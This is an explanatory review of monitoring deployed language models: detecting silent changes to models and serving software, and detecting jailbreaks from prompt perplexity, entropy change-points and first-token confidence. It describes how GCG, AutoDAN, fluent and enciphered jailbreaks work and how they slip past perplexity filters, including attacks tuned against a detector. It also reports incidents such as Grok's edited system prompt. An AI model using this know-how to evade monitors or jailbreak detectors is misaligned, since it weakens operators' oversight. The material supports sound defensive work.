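At a temperature of 0.001, two tokens with equal logits are equally likely. If a change to the model raises one logit by just 0.01, the odds become $e^{10}$ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, in favor of that token, and the other disappears from the replies. If the logits had started 1 apart, the same change would have no visible effect, because the token with the higher logit would be chosen every time before and after.

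Exact ties can occur because limited precision rounds nearby logits to the same value, and noise from server load can tip a near tie either way. The team found border inputs by sending many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produced more than one answer. They sampled five of these prompts 50 times each for a baseline, then three times each at every check. Three draws from a two-way tie all agree a quarter of the time by chance, so a single prompt would cause many false alarms. The score therefore averages the total variation distance between baseline and check over the prompts.

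On a version of TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUROC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. MET, adapted to temperature zero, reached 0.61 at the same price and 0.88 at $67. LT is still cheaper when a provider offers logprobs.

In a live test on 53 endpoints over 23 days, the team found eight changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different 14-billion-parameter model. None of LT's 37 alarms had evidence this strong. Detection was slow, though, because the team counted a change only if the score stayed low for at least four days and then high for at least four more.

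In a separate search, 78% of 131 endpoints had border inputs. The search excluded expensive endpoints, and it failed on two that hide the model's reasoning, because the customer never sees the first token. The leading closed reasoning models often have both traits, so these results are weak evidence that the method would work on them.

### Incidents that users noticed first

Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, changed behaviour three times in 2025 after edits to its system prompt. Fortune (2025) reported that in February users found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and reversed the edit. In May, an unauthorised edit made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa for several hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) recounts that it did so even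 when someone had asked about a baseball player's statistics. Gonzales reported on the technology site eWeek that xAI then promised round-the-clock monitoring. In July, days after xAI updated the prompt again, Grok praised Hitler, and PolitiFact reported that the company temporarily took it offline.

Counting topics would probably have caught the May edit, because South Africa came up in replies to unrelated questions. The February edit would have been harder to catch this way, since it affected only answers about who spreads misinformation. Surprisal under Grok's own distribution would have been a poor signal in both cases, because the new instructions made the new answers probable. However, an answer about South Africa would have had very high surprisal under a reference model given only the baseball question.

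LT could in principle detect all three edits, because the system prompt comes before the "x" and affects the distribution that follows it. But LT can detect an edit only if the test prompt is sent to the model with the edited system prompt. The May edit was to the prompt of the bot on X, so a customer testing xAI's API would probably not have detected it. TinyChange contains no system-prompt changes, so LT's reliability on them is unmeasured.

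Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three bugs in the serving software that degraded some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025. Each bug requires a different monitor.

One bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been rare, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in the middle of English answers. A program that counts the writing systems in a reply could catch this without logprobs, because an English reply should almost never contain Thai. Surprisal might miss it, because the Thai token looks likely if the server computes logprobs from the faulty distribution. In that case, only a reference model or a healthy copy of the same model would give the token a low probability.

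A second bug sometimes removed the most probable token from the candidates. Logprobs could help detect this one if the server records them before the faulty step. The chosen tokens would then have persistently higher surprisal than the distribution's entropy, and at temperature zero the monitor could check whether each chosen token was the most likely one.

The third bug sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of these requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. At 0.8%, a customer sending one test prompt an hour has only about an 18% chance of reaching a wrong server in a day. Even if one reply comes from a wrong server, averaging it with 23 normal ones dilutes the difference. The operator can avoid this problem by testing each group of servers separately.

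Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User reports prompted the investigation, but privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since started testing new software for unexpected characters before it goes live.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, reported a similar decline in 2026. The company's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes their complaints to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that repeatedly deleted its earlier reasoning, and an instruction to write less. The API was unaffected, so testing the model alone by sending a fixed prompt there would not have revealed the decline.

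Counting the assistant's actions was more informative. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a user, analysed 6,852 session files with 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file). Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing first. Like the refusal counts in the previous section, this method compares categories and needs no token probabilities. The symptoms closely match Anthropic's explanation, though Anthropic didn't confirm every claim in Laurenzo's analysis.

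OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a much smaller shift. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%. A KL divergence over all tokens would almost certainly have missed this. If "goblin" had previously been one token in a million (an invented figure), the rise would add about a millionth of a nat to the divergence, far less than chance alone produces in a million-token sample. Counting that one word was enough to detect the shift, but this required knowing which word to count. OpenAI checked "goblin" because users had complained about the model's manner and a safety researcher had noticed its mentions of goblins.

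Finding the cause took months. The first clue was that a personality setting called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, a rate per response about 78 times that of responses without the setting. OpenAI then found that the training reward for this personality favoured creature metaphors, and that these metaphors had spread to responses without the setting.

### Instability within one response

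A batch comparison can't tell an operator that a particular answer is going wrong. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, look for signs of this in the token probabilities of a single response. At each position $t$ they add the entropy to the JS divergence between the current next-token distribution and the previous one:

$$I_t = D_{\text{JS}}(p_t, p_{t-1}) + H(p_t)$$

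The response's score is the largest $I_t$ it reaches, so a brief spike isn't lost in the average.

Suppose that after "The capital of Australia" the model puts nearly all its probability on "is", and after "is" it puts 0.70 on Canberra and 0.25 on Sydney. The two distributions barely overlap, so the JS divergence is close to its maximum of 0.693. With an entropy of 0.75, $I_t$ is about 1.44.

The JS divergence is often near its maximum when nothing is wrong, because the next word in ordinary text usually differs from the last one. Chen and colleagues found that the JS part alone was almost constant for Llama-3.2-1B, and its AUROC for detecting wrong answers was about 0.52, close to guessing. Adding entropy improved detection, so the combined score seems to mostly measure peak entropy for that model.

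On 300 school mathematics problems, the combined score had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.74, depending on the model and temperature. Longer responses give the score more chances to spike, so the team repeated the analysis with only the first 50 tokens. The AUROC was then 0.61 for a Qwen model and 0.67 for Llama, still better than chance. On ReClor, a set of logic questions, higher instability went with correct answers instead of wrong ones. The models got very few of these questions right, and most of their wrong answers came with steady, confident output.

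The timing of the spike may help separate harmful shifts from useful ones. In a further run of 100 problems, Llama answered 46% correctly when the peak came in the first quarter of the response, but 14% when it came in the second half. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early spike can mark a correction, after which the model settles on a sound approach, while a late one leaves too little text in which to recover. Earlier peaks also went with higher accuracy when they measured the peak's position within a fixed early window, so the lack of remaining text can't fully explain the difference.

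The evidence is too thin, though, to justify a monitor that discounts early spikes. Only 14 responses had a late peak, and two of those were correct. Overall accuracy in this run was also about 38%, against 12% for the same model in the main experiment, so the two sets of results may involve different kinds of failure.

### Repetition loops

A repetition loop lowers surprisal. Once a model has written the same sentence several times, another copy becomes likely, and each new copy makes the next one more likely.

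Suppose the sentence has 20 tokens, each with a surprisal of 0.02 nats. The probability of another exact copy is $e^{-0.4}$, or 67%. If that probability stayed constant, the model would write about two more copies on average before breaking off. If the surprisal falls to 0.001 nats per token, the probability rises to 98% and the average to about 50 copies. A low sampling temperature makes the model even less likely to break off.

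An alarm that responds only to high surprisal or entropy will miss a loop. If a response has 100 normal tokens with an entropy of 0.5 nats, followed by 900 looping tokens at 0.001, its mean entropy is about 0.05 nats and it looks exceptionally certain. Chen and colleagues' score does not help either, because a spike before the loop would set the maximum and the loop would not change it.

The operator can add a lower threshold on entropy, such as an alarm when the mean over the last 50 tokens falls below the lowest value seen in validation. Quoted passages, copied code and standard legal wording also have low entropy, so this will flag some good responses. Checking the text directly for repetition gives fewer false alarms. A response that repeats one 20-token sentence 40 times has 791 overlapping runs of ten tokens, but at most 20 different ones. This check needs no logprobs and can stop the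 response long before it reaches its length limit, but it also needs an exception for tasks that call for repetition.

### What an alarm leaves unknown

An alarm from any of these monitors doesn't identify the cause, and *The Invisible Editorial Layer* proves that outputs alone can't. A provider can turn one next-token distribution $P$ into any other, $Q$, by adding $\ln(Q_i/P_i)$ to the logit of each token, as long as every token with zero probability in $P$ also has zero probability in $Q$. In the paper's example, adding −1.03 to the logit for Canberra and +1.03 to the one for Sydney swaps their probabilities. Customers would see the same answers from a model trained to prefer Sydney, so they couldn't tell whether the provider had adjusted the serving software or changed the weights.

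Some changes that LT flags have trivial causes. On one flagged endpoint, the listed tokens had changed but their probabilities had not, which Chauvin and colleagues attribute to a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. Unlike outside customers, the operator can look for the cause by restoring the old prompt, weights or serving software one at a time and rerunning the test.

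The size of a divergence doesn't show whether the change is harmful. A monitor that compares adjacent periods raises an alarm both when a fault begins and when someone repairs it. The operator has to judge the quality of the outputs, and some tests miss a decline that others detect. Anthropic had tested the instruction to write less for several weeks and found no decline. After the complaints, its engineers removed lines from Claude Code's system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed that the instruction lowered performance by 3%.

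## Detecting jailbreaks from the improbability of the prompt

A model computes next-token probabilities as it reads a prompt, so an operator can use them to check for a jailbreak before the model starts its reply. How well this works depends largely on how the attacker produced the prompt.

### Filters for gibberish

In 2023, Zou and colleagues released a program called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It appends a suffix, typically of about 20 tokens, to a request that the model would refuse. It repeatedly swaps tokens in the suffix, keeping the swaps that make a compliant answer more likely. The search doesn't reward readable text, so the suffixes tend to be a jumble of word fragments, code and punctuation.

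In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) generated 1,407 prompts this way and measured their perplexity with GPT-2, a small, older model. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000.

But some ordinary prompts had perplexities ten times higher than those of the attacks. Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts and found the highest values among single words and short phrases, especially those with code, formulas, misspellings or languages other than English. A single typo can raise perplexity sharply. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd".

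Prompt length helps separate suffix attacks from strange but ordinary prompts. A suffix attack is fairly long because it contains a complete request plus the suffix, while the strangest ordinary prompts are mostly very short. Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together. They measured it with F2, which combines recall with precision (the share of alarms that are real) and gives more weight to recall. On the machine-made attacks, F2 rose from 91.6% with a perplexity threshold of 1,000 to 99.1% with the classifier. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set but missed all 23 jailbreaks written by people.

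### Whole prompts, windows and single tokens

Global perplexity, which is computed over the whole prompt, can hide a gibberish suffix just as it can hide a single surprising token. Suppose a 20-token suffix has a mean surprisal of 9 nats and the request before it has a mean of 3. If the request is also 20 tokens long, the mean for the whole prompt is 6 nats, a perplexity of about 400. If the request is 180 tokens long, the mean is 3.6 nats and the perplexity is about 37. The perplexity of the request alone is about 20, so the suffix makes little difference in the longer prompt.

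Windowed perplexity avoids this by splitting the prompt into chunks and using the highest perplexity of any chunk. With chunks of ten tokens, at least one lies entirely inside the suffix. If the surprisal is even across the suffix, that chunk has a perplexity of about 8,100 however long the request is. With chunks of 20 tokens, the suffix might be split evenly between two chunks, each half filled with ordinary text, and the highest perplexity would be only about 400. Very short chunks can cause false alarms, because a single rare name or typo in ordinary text can give a chunk a high perplexity.

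In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested both filters on GCG attacks against five chat models. They set each threshold at the highest perplexity found among plain harmful requests, so the filters let those requests through for the model to refuse. The windowed filter, with ten-token chunks, caught every attack, and the global filter caught nearly all of them. However, the windowed filter flagged 9% of ordinary instructions on average, and the global filter 6%. On one model, Guanaco, the windowed filter flagged 16%. Jain and colleagues consider rejecting one ordinary prompt in ten untenable, and suggest giving flagged prompts a further check instead.

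They also let the attack program optimise for low perplexity. Almost all of the resulting prompts passed the global filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one, and at that point the 20-token suffixes worked little better than asking directly. Shorter suffixes passed the windowed filter more often, up to 32% of the time.

A monitor can also look for the suffix token by token. The difficulty is that a high surprisal at one token says little, so Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, take its neighbours into account. Their method labels each token $i$ as ordinary ($c_i=0$) or adversarial ($c_i=1$), choosing the labels that minimise

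$$\sum_i \big[(1-c_i)\,s_i + c_i(\ln N + \mu)\big] + \lambda\sum_i |c_{i+1}-c_i|$$

Here $s_i$ is the token's surprisal under GPT-2, and $N$ is the number of printable tokens. The method treats adversarial text as tokens drawn uniformly at random from those $N$, which would give each token a surprisal of $\ln N$. The constant $\mu$ makes the method more or less inclined to label tokens adversarial overall, and $\lambda$ penalizes each change of label.

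Hu and colleagues use $\lambda=20$ and $\mu=-1$. If $N$ is 50,000, the adversarial label carries a penalty of 9.8 nats per token. Labeling a lone token with a surprisal of 15 as adversarial would lower the total penalty by 5.2 nats, but switching labels there and back would add 40, so the token stays ordinary. Labeling a 20-token suffix with a mean surprisal of 12 as adversarial lowers the total by 44 nats. If the suffix ends the prompt, this takes only one switch, which adds 20, so the method marks the whole suffix as adversarial.

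The method correctly classified all 107 requests with GCG suffixes and all 107 without, and it found more than 95% of the suffix tokens. This was an easy test, though, because the prompts without suffixes were short, well-formed English requests, with none of the code, foreign text or fragments that caused Alon and Kamfonas's false positives.

### Fluent attacks

Later attack programs look for suffixes that are both effective and readable, which removes much of what these filters detect. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) reports that one such attack raised the highest perplexity in only 2 of 21 examples and the average in 9. The values also varied so much between examples that any threshold would have produced many errors. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, for attacks hidden in emails that the model retrieves, perplexity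 thresholds worked extremely well on unreadable text and poorly on readable text. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy tested a perplexity filter on 100 jailbreak prompts that rely on role-play and similar framing, and it flagged none of them at any of five thresholds.

Entropy may stay somewhat higher than usual throughout a fluent suffix, even if no single token looks odd. To steer the model without writing gibberish, the attack program needs several plausible tokens to choose from at each step, so it does best where entropy is high.

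Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, built a detector called CPD (change-point detection) Online for this kind of sustained rise. It adapts CUSUM (cumulative sum), a statistical test from the 1950s for noticing when a stream of measurements has shifted. The detector needs no training, but the operator has to choose an alarm threshold.

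### How the change-point detector works

1. **Baseline.** The model reads the system prompt, which is the same for every user, and the detector records the entropy at each token. It takes the median $\hat\mu$ of these entropies and their median absolute deviation (MAD), the median distance from $\hat\mu$. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 gives a scale $\hat\sigma$ that would equal the standard deviation if the entropies followed a normal distribution. Unlike a mean and standard deviation, these two numbers hardly react to a few extreme tokens.

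2. **Standardised entropies.** For each token $t$ of the user's message, the detector computes how far its entropy $H_t$ lies from the baseline:

$$Z_t = \frac{H_t-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

3. **Running total.** Starting from $W_0=0$, it adds up these values but never lets the total fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1}+Z_t-k)$$

The slack $k$ is subtracted at every token so that small rises don't accumulate. Alshaalan and Rodrigues use $k=0$ for their main results.

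4. **Alarm.** The detector raises an alarm at the first token where $W_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. For measures such as AUROC, the prompt's score is the highest $W_t$ it reaches.

5. **Onset.** The estimated start of the suffix is the token after the last one at which $W_t$ was zero before the alarm.

For a small example, let the system prompt have seven tokens with entropies of 1.0, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3, 2.6 and 6.0 nats. The median is 2.0. The distances from it are 1.0, 0.5, 0.2, 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 4.0, so the MAD is 0.5 and $\hat\sigma$ is 0.741. (Changing the 6.0 to 3.0 would leave both unchanged.) The user's message has six tokens, and the threshold is 4:

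| Token | Entropy $H_t$ | $Z_t$ | $W_{t-1}+Z_t$ | $W_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | −0.54 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 0.3 | −2.29 | −0.13 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.0 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 1.89 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| 6 | 3.2 | 1.62 | 4.86 | 4.86 |

The alarm comes at token 6, and the estimated onset is token 4. Token 2 has the highest entropy in the message, but the low entropy at token 3 cancels it. Tokens 4 to 6 are each less extreme than token 2, but none of them brings the total down. With a slack of 0.5, the total at token 6 would be 3.36 and there would be no alarm.

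Real thresholds are much higher, such as the 43.9 that Alshaalan and Rodrigues show for LLaMA-2-7B. If the total starts at zero, a suffix with an average $Z$ of 1 would need 44 tokens to reach that threshold, and a 20-token suffix would need an average of about 2.2. GCG suffixes raise the total steeply, and fluent ones more gradually.

### Results on perplexity-matched prompts

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the detector on six open-weight chat models. For each model, they collected 1,012 attack prompts from five automatic methods, including GCG and several that aim for fluency. They drew 1,012 benign prompts from two collections of questions and instructions, one of them multilingual, and chose them to match the perplexity distribution of the fluent attacks.

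This matching makes the test hard for global perplexity by design. Its AUROC ranged from 0.46 to 0.51, which shows that the matching worked but doesn't show how a perplexity filter would do on real traffic. Windowed perplexity is the fairer comparison. For each model, the table gives the window length with the highest F1, which is like F2 but weights precision and recall equally. (Flagging every prompt in this benchmark would give an F1 of 0.67.)

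| Model | Global perplexity, AUROC | Best window, F1 / AUROC | Change-point detector, F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.77 | 0.82 / 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.74 / 0.78 | 0.80 / 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.77 / 0.85 | 0.77 / 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.83 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.80 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.91 |

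The detector has a clear lead on the two LLaMA models. On Vicuna-7B its lead in F1 is only 0.001, and its AUROC is lower than that of a one-token window, which uses only the most surprising token in the prompt. On Vicuna-13B its lead in F1 is 0.03, but the F1 varied between test splits with a standard deviation of 0.11.

The detector also located attacks better than windowed perplexity did. On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks where the alarm came inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for windowed perplexity. The other 20.4% were benign prompts, so no alarm on an attack came before the suffix. These figures describe the position of the alarm, so they don't show how accurate the onset estimate is.

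Together with the F1 of 0.82, they imply that the detector caught about 85% of the attacks and flagged about 22% of the benign prompts. That is too many false alarms for automatic blocking. If one prompt in 100 were an attack and the rates stayed the same, only about one in 27 flagged prompts would be an attack. The detector is more plausible as a low-compute first check to select which prompts go to a safety classifier.

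### Accumulation matters more than entropy

Alshaalan and Rodrigues also ran the same test on LLaMA-2-7B with surprisal in place of entropy, and surprisal did better:

| Method | Surprisal, F1 / AUROC | Entropy, F1 / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Running total | 0.874 / 0.918 | 0.818 / 0.878 |
| Highest single token | 0.734 / 0.783 | 0.699 / 0.706 |

Replacing the single highest value with a running total raised F1 by 0.12 to 0.14, while replacing entropy with surprisal raised it by at most 0.06. So most of the improvement comes from adding up evidence across neighbouring tokens, which is also the idea behind Hu and colleagues' penalty for changing labels. The result also means that fluent suffixes are still somewhat improbable. Their tokens may not stand out individually or raise the prompt's average above that of unusual benign text, but a running total can detect the accumulated excess.

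Alshaalan and Rodrigues still kept entropy for their main detector because, they argue, the system prompt supplies a baseline for entropy but not for surprisal. An operator with enough benign traffic to build a surprisal baseline might choose surprisal instead.

The slack $k$ also affects F1. At $k=0.5$, F1 on the two Vicuna models fell to about 0.70, below that of the best window. At $k=-0.5$, which adds half a unit at every token, F1 rose on all six models, reaching 0.85 on Vicuna-7B. But a negative slack makes the total grow with prompt length even if the entropy never changes, so part of this gain may come from differences in length.

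### Attacks the threshold was not set for

An operator has to set the threshold using known attacks, then use the detector on new ones. Alshaalan and Rodrigues simulated this by leaving out one attack method at a time, choosing the threshold with the other four, and testing on the one left out. The detector's F1 then averaged 0.47 at $k=0$ and 0.48 with the best window.

The fall from about 0.81 exaggerates the detector's decline, because each of these tests contained only 100 to 312 attacks, and with so few attacks the same false positive rate gives a much lower precision. If the detector kept the 85% recall and 22% false positive rate estimated above, and each test used all 1,012 benign prompts, the average F1 would be about 0.56 even if the new attacks were no harder to catch. The comparison also favours windowed perplexity, because the 0.48 uses whichever window length was best in each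 test, and an operator couldn't know that length in advance. Even so, the advantage the detector had on familiar attacks disappeared on the new ones.

All five methods add text at the end of the user's message. Alshaalan and Rodrigues did not test attacks placed at the beginning or hidden in retrieved documents, and they warn that attackers may learn to write suffixes that barely change the entropy. A suffix that lowered the entropy would go undetected, because the running total responds only to rises. The six models have between 7 and 14 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for current models. The detector also needs the next-token distribution at every position in the prompt, so it can't be used with closed models that return only text.

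### The choice of benign prompts

The system prompt supplies the baseline, so whether the detector works depends on how close ordinary users' messages are to that prompt. A system prompt is usually a set of short, formal instructions in one language. If users paste in code or write in another language, the entropies may differ from the baseline for the whole message, and the total will rise just as it does during an attack.

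Long messages are a problem even without such a difference. If the $Z$ values of a harmless message were independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the running total's maximum would average about 13 in a 100-token message and about 40 in a 1,000-token one by chance alone. A threshold of 43.9 is only slightly above the average for the longer message. A positive slack would help, but it can also greatly reduce detection, as the Vicuna results show.

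Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested benign prompts with two and three times the perplexity of the attacks. The detector's average F1 stayed at about 0.82, while the best window's fell from 0.77 to 0.74. But they chose new thresholds for each condition, so these results don't show what happens when traffic changes and the threshold stays the same.

Another detector shows that results can depend heavily on the choice of benign prompts. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) applied the model's final output step to an intermediate layer and measured how the resulting entropy changed from token to token along the prompt. Their score was the share of steps on which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction was down for a Llama and a Qwen model but up for a Gemma model, so a detector that looks only for rises in entropy would fail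 on two of the three.

When the benign prompts came from two general collections, the average AUROC was 0.94 for Llama and Qwen and 0.76 for Gemma. When Nikolenko and colleagues replaced them with harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the average fell below chance, to 0.35 for Llama and Qwen and 0.44 for Gemma. This suggests that the score had been detecting the prompts' style rather than their harmfulness. An operator whose users ask legitimate questions about drugs, weapons or security would need to include such questions when setting the threshold, because testing only on everyday requests would lead the operator to greatly underestimate the false alarms.

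## Detecting jailbreaks from the first tokens of the response

A jailbreak that reads like ordinary text may still leave a trace in the first few next-token distributions of the reply. A monitor can check for this trace before the user sees anything harmful.

### Why the opening carries a signal

Most refusals begin with the same few words. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two safety-trained models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

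These openings largely determine what follows. The base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. The rate fell to 2.1% when Qi and colleagues made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The base model had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by changing only the opening.

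Researchers measured the KL divergence between a safety-trained model and its base model at each token of harmful answers. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that this is because the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal well once it has begun, so training has little error to correct in the later tokens.

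A jailbreak therefore has to overcome the refusal mainly at the first few tokens. As an invented example, suppose it narrowly succeeds, and the model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.55 and "I", the start of a refusal, 0.40. The entropy at that token is about 0.85 nats, which would stand out if the model usually opens its replies with near certainty. But a stronger attack might push "Sure" to 0.99, and the entropy would then be lower than in an ordinary reply.

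The first word can also be the same whether the model refuses or complies. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) compares replies to failed harmful prompts with replies to successful jailbreak versions of those prompts. The first word usually differed for most jailbreak methods, but for a few it was very often identical.

Some newer training methods spread the change over more of the response. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a high KL divergence from the base model throughout their responses to safety prompts. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the request before writing a token that records its decision. The divergence between the versions with and without safety training rises during the assessment, peaks near the decision and then falls. A monitor that reads only the first token from a model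 like this would probably miss most of the signal.

### Free Jailbreak Detection

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, use only the probability of the likeliest first token, which they call the model's confidence. Their method, Free Jailbreak Detection (FJD), has three steps:

1. Put a short, harmless instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant.", before the user's prompt.
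2. Compute the logits for the first token of the reply and divide them by a temperature $\tau$.
3. Apply the softmax function and flag the prompt if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The added instruction is meant to widen the gap between jailbreaks and ordinary prompts. According to Chen, Xia and colleagues, it makes the model more confident about ordinary prompts but has less effect on jailbreaks because they take up most of the model's attention.

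The temperature can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, prompt A produces the logits [10, 9, 1] and prompt B produces [10, 8, 8]. At $\tau=1$, the top probabilities are 0.73 for A and 0.79 for B. At $\tau=2$, they are 0.62 and 0.58. The order reverses because B has two moderately likely tokens below the top one, while A has only one likely alternative. Raising the temperature therefore increases the combined probability of the other tokens more for B (from 0.21 to 0.42) than for A (from 0.27 to 0.38).

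This helps if jailbreaks resemble B, where several alternative tokens have similar probabilities, and the team reports that they do. The operator still needs labelled examples, because the team chose each model's temperature using a training set of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts.

### The signal can point either way

The table gives AUROCs for two of the six models in the main experiments. AutoDAN is a program that evolves readable jailbreaks. The hand-written attacks here set the user's instructions against the model's safety training, and the enciphered ones hide the request in a code. SmoothLLM runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's weights would change if it were trained to comply.

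| Attack and model | Perplexity | SmoothLLM | GradSafe | First token, no added instruction | FJD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, Llama2-13B | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna-13B | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Hand-written, Llama2-13B | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Hand-written, Vicuna-13B | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| Enciphered, Llama2-13B | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
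| Enciphered, Vicuna-13B | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.89 |

Without the added instruction, first-token confidence with temperature scaling had an AUROC of 0.89 against AutoDAN on Llama2-13B but 0.05 on Vicuna-13B. On Vicuna, confidence was almost always higher for the jailbreaks than for the harmless prompts.

An operator could flag high confidence on Vicuna instead, but whether a jailbreak raises or lowers confidence also depends on the attack. On the smaller Vicuna-7B, the AUROC was 0.17 for AutoDAN and 0.80 for enciphered prompts, so flagging high confidence would catch more AutoDAN attacks but fewer enciphered prompts.

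The added instruction mostly corrects this. Without either adjustment, the AUROC for AutoDAN on Vicuna-7B was 0.16. Temperature scaling alone raised it to 0.17, the instruction alone to 0.79, and both together to 0.80.

Perplexity performed close to chance on the hand-written attacks in the table, with AUROCs from 0.49 to 0.53 across the six models. On enciphered prompts, it ranked almost every pair of attack and harmless prompts in the wrong order, because the enciphered prompts share a fixed format and include worked examples, which give them a lower perplexity than the harmless prompts. Perplexity did better on GCG's gibberish suffixes, with an AUROC of at least 0.96 on every model, while FJD ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 on the four Vicuna and Guanaco models.

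FJD's false positive rates are too high for automatic blocking. Against AutoDAN, they ranged from 10% on Llama2-13B, with 96% recall, to 44% on Guanaco-13B, with 87% recall. On Vicuna-7B, FJD flagged 23% of harmless prompts and missed about a third of the attacks.

FJD adds hardly any computing time, but its instruction is part of every prompt, so it also changes the replies that ordinary users receive. In the team's tests, one benchmark of answer quality rose from 9.4 to 19.6 and another fell from 0.5 to 0.4, so an operator would need to check the effect on the service's own tasks.

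An attacker who knows how FJD works and has the model's weights can defeat it. When Chen, Xia and colleagues optimised an attack against FJD on Vicuna-7B, the AUROC fell to 0.48. Attacks optimised on other models and transferred to Vicuna were much easier to detect, with AUROCs of about 0.9.

### Learning the pattern from examples

A trained classifier can detect jailbreaks even if the operator doesn't know in advance whether they raise or lower the model's confidence. Candogan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models*, record the surprisal of the 50 most likely tokens at each of the first five positions, which gives 250 numbers per response. They use these numbers to train a support vector machine, a standard classifier that learns a boundary between two groups of labelled examples. The operator has to hold back the first five tokens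 until the classifier has run, but doesn't need a second language model.

On Llama 2, the method caught at least 99.75% of GCG and AutoDAN attacks and flagged at most 0.25% of harmless prompts. It did worse on Vicuna-13B, where it flagged about 12% of harmless prompts. There it caught 99% of GCG attacks and 96% of AutoDAN attacks, but 79% and 84% for two types of attack in which another language model writes or rephrases the request.

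Many interfaces return only a few logprobs, so the team also tried the top five tokens at 25 positions:

| Model | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 100% | 0.5% |
| Vicuna-13B | 79% | 14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87% | 10% |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 9.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91% | 13% |

The GPT-4 figures are imprecise because the test included only 40 attacks.

The classifier needs training examples of the kind of attack it is meant to detect. On Vicuna, training on GCG alone gave 98% recall on GCG, and training on AutoDAN alone gave 98.5% recall on AutoDAN, but neither classifier caught any of the other attack. This is consistent with FJD's results, where different attacks moved the same model's confidence in different directions. Detection transferred better between related attacks. A classifier trained on one of the two attacks written by a language model caught 84% of the other.

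Classifiers can also mistake unfamiliar harmless prompts for jailbreaks. When Candogan and colleagues tested the Vicuna classifier on programming tasks, it flagged 67.6% of them. Adding 200 such tasks to the training data cut this to 8.6%. On Llama 2, the rate was 0.2% without the extra examples.

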